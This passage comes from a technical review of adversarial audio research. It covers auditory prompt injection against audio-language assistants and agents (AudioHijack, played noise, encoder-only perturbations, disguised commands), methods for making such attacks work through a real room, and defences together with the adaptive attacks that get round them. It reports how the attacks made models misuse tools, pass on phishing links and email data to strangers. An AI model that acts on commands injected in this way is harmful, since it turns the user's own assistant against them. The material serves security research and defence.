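Other designs allow authorised recording. In *SpeechGuard*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe recoverable protection. *Phoneme-Based Proactive Anti-Eavesdropping with Controlled Recording Privilege* (2024) applies the same idea to the ultrasonic jammer InfoMasker, which makes recordings hard for people and machines to understand but preserves a controlled right to record. Both designs raise the question of who should be allowed to record, particularly when the person seeking protection distrusts their employer or government.

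Scammers could use these systems too. *Robot Operator* (2026) describes a small robot that protects people from phone fraud. It transcribes internet calls with a version of Whisper while a language model talks to the caller, and it tells the user to answer if the software classifies the call as safe. EchoGuard could run alongside it because EchoGuard alters only the victim's voice. But a scammer could run a synthetic voice through a similar program, and the software would then have to classify the call from a faulty transcript.

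Jin and colleagues say that people must apply for permission to use AudioShield and promise not to misuse it. They have also published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it without asking.

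## Attacks on AI models that take audio directly

AudioShield succeeds whenever the transcript is wrong. Assistants built on audio-language models also answer questions about a recording, and some can search the web, download files or send email. A perturbation in their input can change what they tell the user or do on the user's behalf.

The attacker here is usually a third party who might post a video, send a voice message or join an online meeting. Someone else later gives the recording to an assistant and asks for a summary. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model treats instructions hidden in data as if they came from the user, and auditory prompt injection when the data is sound.

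In a jailbreak, the user is the one trying to get forbidden content out of the model, so they have no reason to hide the altered sound from themselves. An injection mustn't sound suspicious, because the user is the victim and may well play the recording. The attacker in an injection also controls only the recording and can't know what the user will ask about it.

### Why unknown instructions make the attack hard

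Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. The attacker has access to the model's parameters and alters a recording until the model is likely to give a reply that the attacker chose. If that reply announces an action, the model often carries it out, because a language model bases each new token on the ones it has already written.

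The same recording might come with a request to transcribe it, a question about the speaker's language or a spoken instruction, and each changes the model's probabilities. When the researchers optimised a clip for only one pair of instructions, it caused the intended behaviour under new instructions 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the behaviour.

The researchers traced the problem to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model chooses the next one. The weights add up to one, so more weight on the user's instruction leaves less for the recording. In failed attacks, the instruction got most of the weight. The team therefore optimised each clip against many sample instructions and favoured changes that shifted weight to the recording. The success rate under new instructions then stayed above 77%.

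Controlling the wording of a model's reply, whatever the instruction, takes a larger perturbation than causing a wrong transcript, and added noise of that size is easy to hear. Like AdvReverb, AudioHijack filters the recording with something close to a measured room response rather than adding noise. It varies the filter from one short stretch of the recording to the next.

### Results on open models and commercial agents

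Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and small models designed for phones. They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, giving false information, passing on a phishing link, adopting a strange persona and misusing tools. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% under instructions that the researchers hadn't used when searching for the attacks.

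The tests of the first five kinds involved 13,000 trials but only about 130 altered clips, one for each pairing of a model with a target reply. Testing one clip with 100 instructions shows how reliably that clip works, but is weaker evidence of how often a new clip would work. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes repeated the false information and then corrected it.

SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, with success rates between 15% and 42%. It converts sound into audio tokens by matching each short stretch to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Chen and colleagues attribute its resistance to the list having only 1,000 entries. With so few entries, a small change in the sound often leaves the match unchanged. The result also fits Luo and colleagues' view that continuous signals are easier to attack. But two other token-based models, with more than 16,300 entries each, were about as vulnerable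 as the rest, so the size of the list may matter more than the use of tokens, though one resistant model is too few to be sure.

Longer recordings also weakened the attack. When the researchers altered only a short segment, the success rate for making the smallest model answer that it heard nothing fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one. The search took at least half an hour in these tests, so someone attacking a live meeting would have to prepare the sound beforehand.

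The team then tried the attack on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI.

| Intended misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
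| Adopting a strange persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had made the clips on openly released versions of the first two models. They attacked Voxtral Small with clips made for Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a much smaller language model. Success was lower for every misbehaviour, and lowest for the phishing link, where a single wrong character spoils the result.

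These percentages are also somewhat inflated, because the team used only trials that had already succeeded on the local model. Voxtral Mini misused tools in about 86% of local trials on average. If the trials that failed locally would also have failed on the agent, the 65% in the table would fall to about 56%, which is still a serious failure rate for software that can send email. Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to both companies and gave them example attacks.

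### Background noise and attacks on the encoder

An attacker can also play a sound near someone else's device. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) used full access to Qwen2-Audio to search for a few seconds of noise that would make the model output a wake phrase, alone or followed by an order to delete calendar entries or send money. When they fed the noise in as a file, it worked every time in all 12 combinations of target, length and loudness.

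In the over-the-air test, a laptop played the noise, a phone recorded it, and the researchers gave the recording to the model. Noise optimised to survive several kinds of random distortion worked in all ten trials, while noise optimised without allowing for distortion never worked.

The ten successes came from varying the random seed that the model used to generate its reply, not from playing the audio ten separate times. Even ten independent successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 74%. The result shows that the attack can work through a loudspeaker and a microphone, but not how often it would work in other rooms. The model also had no calendar or bank account to control, so success meant only that it produced the words the attacker wanted. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup left out real wake-word detection and password checks.

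They also made untargeted noise to play while a user was speaking. They tested it on 2,000 short audiobook clips, fed in as files, and measured errors against the model's transcripts of the clean speech. The louder version produced a word error rate of 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. For the quieter version the rates were 28% and 21%, so most of the damage would have occurred with random noise too.

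*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) describes an attack that needs less access because it targets only the audio encoder. Many companies combine an open encoder, such as Whisper's, with a private language model. The language model receives sound only through the encoder, so an attacker may not need access to the rest of the system if they can make the encoder's output resemble its output for a spoken command.

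The researchers used audiobook speech to compute one universal perturbation for each of three commands. They then added each perturbation to 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, which included one-second keywords and phone-quality speech in American, British and Australian accents. Qwen2-Audio produced exactly the target words 92.6% of the time for an order to unlock a door, 91.5% for a threat to delete the user's data and 72.8% for a wake phrase, counting common misspellings of the wake phrase as correct. Random noise of the same size never worked. The search for a perturbation used half as much memory as one that ran through the whole model, and was 3.7 times as fast.

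As in the room test, the model repeated a command but had no lock to open. Ziv and colleagues also tested only one model, using its own encoder, so they didn't show that a perturbation would also work on a private system built on the same encoder. The Voxtral Small results are better evidence on that question, and they suggest that sharing an encoder helps the attacker a good deal but doesn't guarantee success.

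### Closed models

When an attacker has no access to a model closely related to the target, causing errors is easier than controlling the reply. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, from November 2026, describes an untargeted attack that pushes the outputs of several open encoders away from their normal values. It worked on systems whose parameters the researchers didn't have, including Gemini 3 Flash, which had a word error rate of 81.3% on altered Chinese recordings. Across four audio-language models and three collections of speech, the attack produced an average word error rate of 58.3%, compared with 38.7% for AudioShield.

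The altered recordings also made the models worse at answering questions about audio. Another language model graded the answers, and Gemini 3 Flash's average score fell from 7.81 to 5.89. An attacker could use this to make an assistant unreliable, but the study did not test attacks meant to make a closed model say or do something specific.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, got closed models to follow an attacker's commands using disguised speech rather than optimised perturbations. They overlaid the commands on the user's own speech, disguising them with methods such as ultrasound, distortion and foreign languages. They then recorded which tools 11 models tried to use in a sandbox, where the actions had no real effect. Averaged over ten kinds of disguise, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's command 69.1% of the time and GPT-4o's audio version 49.6%.

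Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 27%. But without an attack, it carried out only 42% of the user's own instructions, while Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93%. Its apparent resistance may just reflect trouble following speech. If so, better speech understanding could make models easier to attack this way, because they would recover more of a disguised command.

Liu and colleagues showed that closed models will act on speech from someone other than the user, but their results aren't evidence that a reverberation-like perturbation computed on an open model would work on a closed one. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026. The newest closed models they tested were from the Gemini 3 generation.

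### How well the attacks are hidden

CyberInsider's headline about AudioHijack, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, overstates the evidence, because the attack adds an audible echo. Whether the attack goes unnoticed depends on whether users would find the echo suspicious, but Chen and colleagues ran no listening tests.

| Attack | What a user might hear | Evidence that it is hidden |
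|---|---|---|
| AudioHijack (Chen and colleagues) | Extra reverberation | SNR, PESQ and similar formulas |
| Noise in a room (Sadasivan and colleagues) | Background noise | A cap on its amplitude |
| Encoder-only attack (Ziv and colleagues) | Noise under the recording | A lower cap, and a spectrogram that looks unchanged |
| Untargeted attack (*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*) | Partly masked noise | Ratings from 20 listeners |
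| Disguised commands (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing, odd noises or unfamiliar speech | 20 volunteers using a phone |

For speech, AudioHijack had an SNR of 29.3 dB and a PESQ score of 3.16, compared with 22.2 dB and 2.23 for the better of two attacks that added noise. But the researchers compared AudioHijack's clips with recordings that already had ordinary reverberation, as with AdvReverb's high SNR, whereas they compared the noisy clips with the originals. The figures therefore show that AudioHijack's echo is close to a natural one, but they don't show that it is harder to notice than the noise.

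That may be enough for the attacker. A user who downloads a stranger's video has no unaltered original to compare it with, and many videos are recorded in echoing rooms. Many users ask for a summary because they don't want to listen. Some agents also fetch audio from web pages or messages by themselves, so nobody may hear it.

The evidence that listeners would not notice the two noise attacks is weaker. In the room test, Sadasivan and colleagues let the noise reach a tenth of full scale, 25 times the cap that MUTE used for protecting recordings. Ziv and colleagues allowed a fiftieth, or five times MUTE's cap. They call their perturbation imperceptible because the spectrogram looks nearly the same with and without it, but a spectrogram can look nearly unchanged even when the added hiss is easy to hear. Neither study included a listening test. The noise might still be plausible in a café, where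 people expect background noise.

Listeners in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* heard altered versions of four sentences alongside the originals. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated these versions 3.01 for sound quality, 4.32 for content and 3.87 for similarity of voice. The paper's stated aim was to keep the audio usable, not to make the noise imperceptible, and it compares the noise to that of a café or street. By the earlier definitions, the ratings are evidence that the change is tolerable.

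Liu and colleagues ran the only test in which people were using an assistant when the attack happened. Their 20 volunteers, all from the researchers' own laboratory, gave 600 judgements without knowing when an attack would happen or what form it would take. They seldom noticed the ultrasonic commands, about 60% of which the phone carried out, but often noticed distorted ones. When the commands used dialects or other unfamiliar speech, the volunteers could hear a voice but didn't understand what it said. Similarly, Yakura and Sakuma's listeners had noticed something odd in the music without making out the hidden phrase.

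### Defences and confirmation

Chen and colleagues tried several defences against AudioHijack. Warning the model about injected instructions, with examples, lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for most misbehaviours. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. This check missed nearly all the refusals and claims of silence, because a refusal still looks like a response to the user.

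Two other methods tested whether the model's output was unusually sensitive to changes in its input. One hid some audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Its equal error rate, the rate at which misses and false alarms are equally common, was between 21% and 36%. The other, adapted from a defence for speech recognisers called WaveGuard, distorted the recording slightly and did little better than guessing.

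AudioHijack has to draw the model's attention away from the user's instruction, which leaves a pattern in the attention weights. The best detector, a simple classifier, used this pattern to catch 93% of attacks, and 98% of the clips it flagged were attacks. When the researchers made the attack draw less attention, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

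Even the first result might be hard to use. If half the test clips were altered, those figures imply that the detector flagged about 1.9% of normal recordings. A service where one recording in 10,000 is an attack would then get about 190 false alarms for each real attack. The detector also needs access to the model's internal workings, so in practice only the provider could run it.

Sadasivan and colleagues had more success with compression. They passed the noise through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, before giving it to the model. This stopped the recorded version every time and the original file nearly every time. Instructing the model to ignore background noise had no effect on the wake phrase. The researchers expect that an attacker who knew about the compression could account for it in the search. Chen and colleagues didn't test EnCodec against AudioHijack. An echo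 may survive compression better than noise because it consists of speech.

The defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* separates overlapping sounds and blocks a request if it finds a second voice giving what looks like a command. It cut the average success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5% on streets, on buses and in parks, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. The defence would probably miss AudioHijack, which adds no second voice.

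Asking the user for permission before acting is a defense that doesn't depend on detecting the attack. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacker tried to make a model look up calendar entries and email them to a stranger. Voxtral Mini often asked for confirmation before sending the email, without being told to, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for the other two models. An agent that always required approval would have sent the email only if the user agreed.

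People approve things carelessly, especially when they are asked often. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm as a fallback when their detector raises an alarm, but in a busy meeting the user would be asked needlessly about one in three normal requests. The question should name the action and the recipient, and a tap on the screen is safer than a spoken "yes", which an attacker in the room could supply.

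User confirmation protects only against unwanted actions. If an assistant wrongly reports that a recording is silent, or presents a false claim as a summary of it, the user has nothing to approve and may discover the error only by listening to the recording.

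## Playing the altered sound through a real room

Researchers fed most of the attacks in the last section into the models as audio files. An attacker targeting a smart speaker has to play the sound aloud, and what the microphone picks up differs from the file in ways the attacker can't fully predict. Carlini and Wagner's examples all failed when played aloud.

### What reaches the microphone

If x is the original recording, δ the perturbation, h the combined response of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, and n the background noise, the microphone receives

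h * (x + δ) + n = h * x + h * δ + n.

The room filters the speech and the perturbation alike, so the balance between them at any one frequency stays roughly the same. But some frequencies arrive stronger than others, and echoes of earlier sounds overlap with later frames. A perturbation that only just misled the recogniser when fed in as a file may therefore fail when played in a room.

Background noise can also drown out the perturbation. *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering* (O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) tested attacks in a small room with 41 dB of background noise. The attack audio, played from a metre away, reached the microphone at 60 dB. A perturbation 31 dB quieter than the speech, the average for Carlini and Wagner's examples, would have arrived at about 29 dB, well below the noise.

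The attacker can't control where the recogniser's first frame begins. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* cites earlier work showing that a search can tune a perturbation so closely to one alignment of the frames that a shift of a few milliseconds makes it fail.

The equipment also changes the sound. Small loudspeakers reproduce little bass, and loud playback can overload a microphone. When Szurley and Kolter played their loudest signals in an echo-free chamber, the signals clipped and the transcripts matched the target less closely. A phone may then suppress noise, adjust the volume and compress the recording. Compression is especially damaging to masked perturbations, because many audio formats save space by discarding masked sound.

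### Averaging over many rooms

An attacker could measure h and include it in the search, but that requires access to the room, and h changes whenever someone moves the microphone. The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues developed for images. They 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier recognised as a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the attacker chooses δ to

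minimise the average over h and n of ℓ(f(h * (x + δ) + n), y).

The program repeatedly draws a few rooms at random, simulates playing the sound in them, and adjusts δ to lower the loss. It samples rooms this way because averaging over every possible room is impossible. A simple simulator needs only the dimensions of a box-shaped room, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

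Suppose one perturbation gives the target sentence a probability of 90% in one room and 1% in nine others, while another gives it 50% in all ten. The first has an average loss of about 4.2 and the second about 0.7, so the search selects the second, even though it does worse in the first room.

Simulations differ in what else they include. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes averaging over more than 700 rooms at every step. Its method applies the same filter before the simulated room for the loudspeaker and after it for the microphone, because most commercial loudspeakers and microphones alter frequencies in similar ways. O'Reilly and colleagues also varied the timing, added recorded background noise and removed the highest and lowest frequencies.

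### Why robust perturbations are easier to hear

A perturbation that has to work in many rooms can't rely on details that only one room preserves, and it has to be loud enough to survive noise. In the 2023 tests of the integrated algorithm, adding simulated rooms to the search lowered the average SNR from 22.7 to 15.6 dB, so the perturbation had about five times as much power.

The room can also undo masking. In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 hertz masks anything below about 45 dB at 1,170 hertz, so it would hide a 44 dB perturbation there. Suppose the room adds one echo at half amplitude, which travels five metres further than the direct sound and arrives 14.5 milliseconds later. At 1,000 hertz the echo is half a cycle out of step with the direct sound, so the masking tone drops to 64 dB. At 1,170 hertz it is almost exactly in step, so the perturbation rises to 47.5 dB. The weaker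 tone masks only sounds below about 37 dB at that frequency, so the perturbation is now about 10 dB above the threshold.

Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, tried to keep the perturbation inaudible in simulated attacks on noise-removal software. They required the perturbation to stay below the masking threshold after the room had filtered it, and lowered the threshold by 12 dB because listeners had heard earlier masked perturbations.

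If the sound stays in a file, a program can turn down any frequency that exceeds its limit. When the sound plays through a room, a change to one part of δ affects several later frames, so the program has to search for a perturbation that meets all the limits at once. Schwarzer and colleagues found this much harder, even with a single, known room response. In a real room, a person in another chair hears the sound through a different response, and the perturbation would have to stay masked there too.

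### Imperio

In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) used simulated rooms to attack Kaldi, the recogniser that much the same team had attacked with masking in 2018. They again had full access to its parameters. They played the altered audio in a laboratory with adjustable reverberation, using 20 examples per setting and playing each five times, except for a few that were too distorted to play. Error rates here measure how much the transcript differs from the attacker's target, so a lower rate means a better attack.

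| Reverberation time of the laboratory | Short simulated echoes | Long simulated echoes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 seconds | 42.2% (5 of 20 exact) | 33.3% (2 of 20 exact) |
| 0.51 seconds | 68.9% (1 of 20) | 42.0% (2 of 20) |
| 0.65 seconds | 91.6% (none) | 68.7% (2 of 20) |

Simulating longer echoes lowered the error rate at every reverberation time, but reduced the SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. At 3.2 dB, the perturbation has nearly half the power of the speech. The team calculated these SNRs after applying a measured room response to both signals, so they are a better guide than the file's SNR to what someone in the room would hear.

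Limiting the changes with a model of hearing raised the SNR to only 5.5 dB and increased the error rate in the least reverberant setting from 33.3% to 69.6%. Two of the 20 examples still worked.

The team then tested three other rooms. With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, the error rate was 40.0% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74.0% in an office. The lecture room had the longest reverberation time of the three, so reverberation time alone doesn't predict how well an attack will work. With the direct path blocked, the rates rose to 71.3%, 62.0% and 82.7%, respectively. Only one of these 60 attempts produced the exact target, with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. In the laboratory, error rates generally rose with distance, though without the hearing model they fell again at the longer distances.

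In another test, the researchers limited the simulated rooms to ones resembling the laboratory and checked progress with an acoustic response measured there. For speech, this tailored version had an error rate of 65.0%, compared with 42.2% for the generic one, and Schönherr and colleagues concluded that an attacker is better off not tailoring the attack. But the team counted only exact transcripts as successes, and each version produced six from 60 examples across speech, music and birdsong. The samples were also small, and two successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 32%.

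### The integrated algorithm of 2023

Qin and colleagues first found a perturbation that worked, then added their masking penalty in a second stage. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* describes a search that includes the penalty and the simulated rooms from the start. A neural network generates new room responses at every step, so the search can't tune the perturbation to a fixed set.

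The researchers had full access to the recogniser's parameters. They made four versions of the attack, using 50 audiobook recordings and four target sentences. The table gives each version's error rate against the target in simulated rooms, and the share of clips that listeners judged clean.

| Version | Error rate in simulation | SNR | Judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rooms nor masking | 100% | 22.7 dB | 14% |
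| Rooms only | 36.5% | 15.6 dB | 2% |
| Masking only | 100% | 7.1 dB | 36% |
| Rooms and masking | 26.4% | 3.6 dB | 6% |

Listeners judged 82% of the unaltered recordings clean. According to the paper's abstract, masking improved the SNR, but in its results the SNR was worse with masking. As in Szurley and Kolter's tests, masking allowed louder perturbations. The combined version's perturbations had about 16 times as much power as those of the version with rooms only, which may also be why it did better in simulation.

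The real-room test took place in a small, quiet office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone. None of the four versions produced its exact target. The combined version sounded better than the rooms-only version but had a slightly higher error rate, 97.4% compared with 94.8%. (The paper's tables conflict over which version scored 94.8%, but its text and two of the tables match the figures given here.) At three metres, the rooms-only version's error rate rose to 99.0%.

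For the shortest target sentence, that version produced an exact transcript in 86% of simulated trials and in none of the office trials. The researchers suspect their simulation lacked the characteristics of the loudspeaker and microphone.

The researchers did better after narrowing the simulated reverberation times to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds. The error rate fell to 74.8%, 8.4% of playings produced the exact target, and two of the 50 recordings worked every time. This contradicts the finding in *IMPERIO* that tailoring made the attack worse. But the researchers found the best range by trying several in the office itself, which would be difficult in a stranger's home.

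Masking also helped much less once the perturbation had to work when played in a room. Listeners judged 44% of the clips made with masking alone to be identical to the original, but none of the clips made with both masking and room robustness. They ranked the quality of the clips with both about the same as that of clips with neither.

### Room for Error

*IMPERIO* and the 2023 study together covered five real rooms. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue in *Room for Error* that researchers have left out important acoustics because attacks are hard to test physically on a large scale. The omissions include factors that determine whether people notice an attack, and the way a room's geometry changes the sound. In their view, these gaps undermine the field's understanding of the risk.

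The study combined real-world tests with a fast simulator and ran more than eight million evaluations. Taking acoustics into account raised the word error rates of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would take an error rate of 20% to about 39%. A higher error rate means a stronger attack. The 94.5% figure is the largest increase reported, so the typical one was smaller.

The result suggests that tests of attacks designed without regard to acoustics can understate the danger, because an attacker who plans for the room may succeed where a perturbation made for a file fails. The result doesn't conflict with the low rates of exact transcripts in the earlier studies, since damaging a transcript is easier than producing a chosen sentence.

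Cullen and colleagues also propose a "Dual-Form Signal to Noise Ratio", which separates how well a sound is hidden at its source from how strongly it affects the victim's system. One number isn't enough to describe both. Suppose a talker's voice measures 60 dB at one metre, and a perturbation from a separate loudspeaker measures 50 dB at one metre. Without reflections, each level falls by 6 dB when the distance from its source doubles.

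| Position | Speech | Perturbation | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metre from each source | 60 dB | 50 dB | 10 dB |
| Microphone, 0.5 m from the talker and 4 m from the loudspeaker | 66 dB | 38 dB | 28 dB |
| Bystander, 4 m from the talker and 0.5 m from the loudspeaker | 48 dB | 56 dB | −8 dB |

The bystander hears the perturbation over the speech, while the microphone barely picks it up. If the loudspeaker were next to the microphone instead, the attack would be stronger and a distant bystander might hear nothing. Reflections would reduce these differences in a real room, but an SNR calculated from the files would still not measure them.

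Running eight million simulations nearly rules out chance, but any fault in the simulator affects all of them. The 2023 study shows how serious that can be. The far-field recognition benchmark by Saini and colleagues is a useful model because they used a simulator that had been checked against measurements and changed one acoustic factor at a time, keeping the talkers, words and random noise fixed.

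Simulation seems more reliable for simpler tasks. *AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, reports a success rate of 85.3% with simulated room responses and 80.0% with real ones. The type of background noise mattered far more than whether the room was simulated or real. At an SNR of 10 dB, white noise cut the success rate to 7.5%, while the babble of other voices left it at 90.9%, so a claim that an attack works in noise means little unless it specifies the type of noise.

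Physical tests are still small. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) tested attacks outdoors on a busy evening and in a parked car with the engine off. Both tests used one loudspeaker, with the recording device 18 inches in front of it and all adjustable audio processing switched off. *GhostPrefix* tested attacks in an office, an apartment and a car in three states, and reports that training against simulated distortion carried over to all these settings. Sadasivan and colleagues' ten successes, described in the last section, came from a single laptop and phone.

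### Filters in a second room

AdvReverb and AudioHijack add an artificial room's echoes to a recording, and playing it aloud adds a real room's echoes. *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection* points out that a live voice picks up echoes from one room, while a recording made in one room and replayed in another picks up echoes from both. Software can look for signs of the second set of echoes to tell a replay from a live voice.

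Suppose the designed filter r and the real room h each add one echo at half amplitude, the filter's after 10 milliseconds and the room's after 12. The microphone picks up both, plus a third at quarter amplitude after 22 milliseconds. At each frequency, the gains of the filter and the room add in decibels, so the designed pattern remains, with the room's added to it. The order of fixed filters makes no difference, so the same is true when a caller's voice picks up echoes from their own room before a program filters it.

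An additive perturbation also passes through h along with the speech, so neither kind has a clear mathematical advantage. The practical argument for filters is that listeners tolerate much larger changes when the changes sound natural, and larger changes are more likely to survive playback in a room.

O'Reilly and colleagues made a rare direct comparison of two attacks on a speaker-verification program. One used a filter that changed from one short frame to the next, and the other used an additive perturbation based on Qin and colleagues' masking method. The researchers used the same simulated distortions in both searches, then played 40 examples of each attack in a real room.

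| Test | Filter | Additive perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rooms | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Real room, 1 metre | 100% | 92.5% |
| Real room, 3.5 metres | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The difference at one metre comes from three failures, all with additive perturbations. If the two methods were equally reliable, three failures would all come from the same method a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that filters survive a room better.

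The evidence on how the attacks sound is stronger. In 1,200 comparisons, listeners judged the filtered clip closer to the original 65.9% of the time, even though the filter's changes had about 11 times as much power. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a filter can match an additive attack in a real room and be less noticeable. But their filter reshaped the frequencies of the speech and did not imitate a room, so the result may not apply to artificial echoes.

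For AdvReverb, the nearest evidence is a detection test in which Chen and colleagues added simulated reverberation and noise to the altered clips and checked whether the model's output changed. It usually did, and it changed more for an altered clip than for an unaltered one 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. This suggests that playing the clips in a real room would often disrupt the attack. When the researchers included the same distortions in the search for the perturbation, those figures fell to between 55% and 73%, and the attack still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time. So a reverberant perturbation seems to need training on simulated rooms as much as an additive one does. AdvReverb's listening test used a real loudspeaker, but its reported success rates appear to come from audio files, so they don't show how often it would mislead a recogniser across a real room.

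## Removing, detecting and resisting perturbations

Playback in a real room often ruins a perturbation, and defenders can try to do the same deliberately. They can discard sound that people can't hear, check whether a small change to the recording alters the transcript, clean the recording with a trained model, or train the recogniser on altered speech. Most of these methods work well against perturbations made without them in mind. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and accounts for it when searching for a perturbation, is a harder test.

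### Discarding inaudible sound

*Dompteur* is designed so that people can hear any attack that works. It is not meant to stop every attack, since an attacker who can change a recording without limit could replace it with a spoken command.

The system calculates a masking threshold for each frame, much as an MP3 encoder does, and sets every component at or below it to zero. It also removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. A margin, Φ, makes the filter stricter. At Φ = 12, a component must be more than 12 dB above the threshold to be kept. The researchers trained Kaldi from scratch on speech filtered this way. When they gave filtered speech to an ordinary copy of Kaldi, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, which suggests that it had been relying on sound people can't hear. The version trained on filtered speech had an error rate of 6.10% at Φ = 0.

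An adaptive attacker with full access then tried to make each system transcribe 50 recordings as a chosen sentence, keeping the successful version of each recording that had the least noise.

| System | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
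| Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

The paper's main claim is that the defence forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure comes from comparing ordinary Kaldi with Φ = 12, so it depends on only two successful examples. The steady trend across the table is better evidence. The strictest setting stopped every attack but raised the error rate on unaltered speech to 7.83%, compared with 5.55% when the researchers only removed the highest and lowest frequencies.

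In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated six versions of each clip, and the ratings differed significantly between versions. But the six included the original and a deliberately noisy version, so the ratings would probably have differed significantly even if the defence had achieved nothing.

In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj (2024) tried similar ideas on newer types of recogniser. One of their front ends deletes masked sound. Another, DoGSpec, imitates lateral suppression, in which energy at one frequency weakens the ear's response to neighbouring frequencies. They tested Qin and colleagues' masking attack on ten recordings. The successful perturbations had an SNR of 21.3 dB against an ordinary mel spectrogram, 10.8 dB against the masking front end and 8.6 dB against DoGSpec, so they were much louder against both defences.

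DoGSpec barely affected the error rate on clean audiobook recordings, but raised it from 7.52% to 8.21% on TED talks. The masking front end raised the error rate from 6.04% to 7.85% on harder audiobook recordings, and also performed worse under ordinary noise.

Shah and Raj suspect that the masking front end looks stronger than it is. Its abrupt cut-off may leave the attacker's search without a useful gradient, and a better search could succeed. *Dompteur* uses a similar cut-off, so the failure of all 50 attacks against it doesn't prove that no attack exists.

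### Comparing transcripts before and after a change

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used the fragility of adversarial examples to detect them. Their program transcribes a recording x, alters the recording with a function g and transcribes it again. It raises an alarm if

difference between f(x) and f(g(x)) > t,

where the difference is the share of characters that changed and t is a threshold. Ordinary speech should keep its transcript after a mild change, while a carefully tuned perturbation should lose its effect.

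Hussain and colleagues tried five changes to the audio. Three were simple: weakening high and low frequencies, storing each sample with fewer bits, and lowering the sampling rate. The other two rebuilt the sound from a compact description. Mel inversion reduces speech to a mel spectrogram and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding describes how the vocal tract shapes the sound and applies that description to fresh random noise.

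The table shows how accurately the program detected Carlini and Wagner's attack, and how loud an adaptive attacker had to make the perturbation to defeat the program. Each level is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech.

| Change to the recording | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Perturbation needed by an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −45.3 dB |
| Weaker high and low frequencies | 99.5% | −44.1 dB |
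| Fewer bits | 98.5% | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 100% | −15.1 dB |

The adaptive attacker minimised ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + ℓ(f(g(x + δ)), y), so that the transcripts before and after the transformation g both matched the target. This attack defeated the three simple changes with perturbations quieter than the average in Carlini and Wagner's original experiments. Against the other two, the perturbation had to be plainly audible, because a faint one didn't survive the rebuilding.

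Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, suggest that removing high frequencies could protect Whisper from perturbations that suppress part of its transcript. A similar filter in the earlier *WaveGuard* worked almost perfectly against attackers who did not know about it, but those who did had to make their perturbations only about 1 dB louder.

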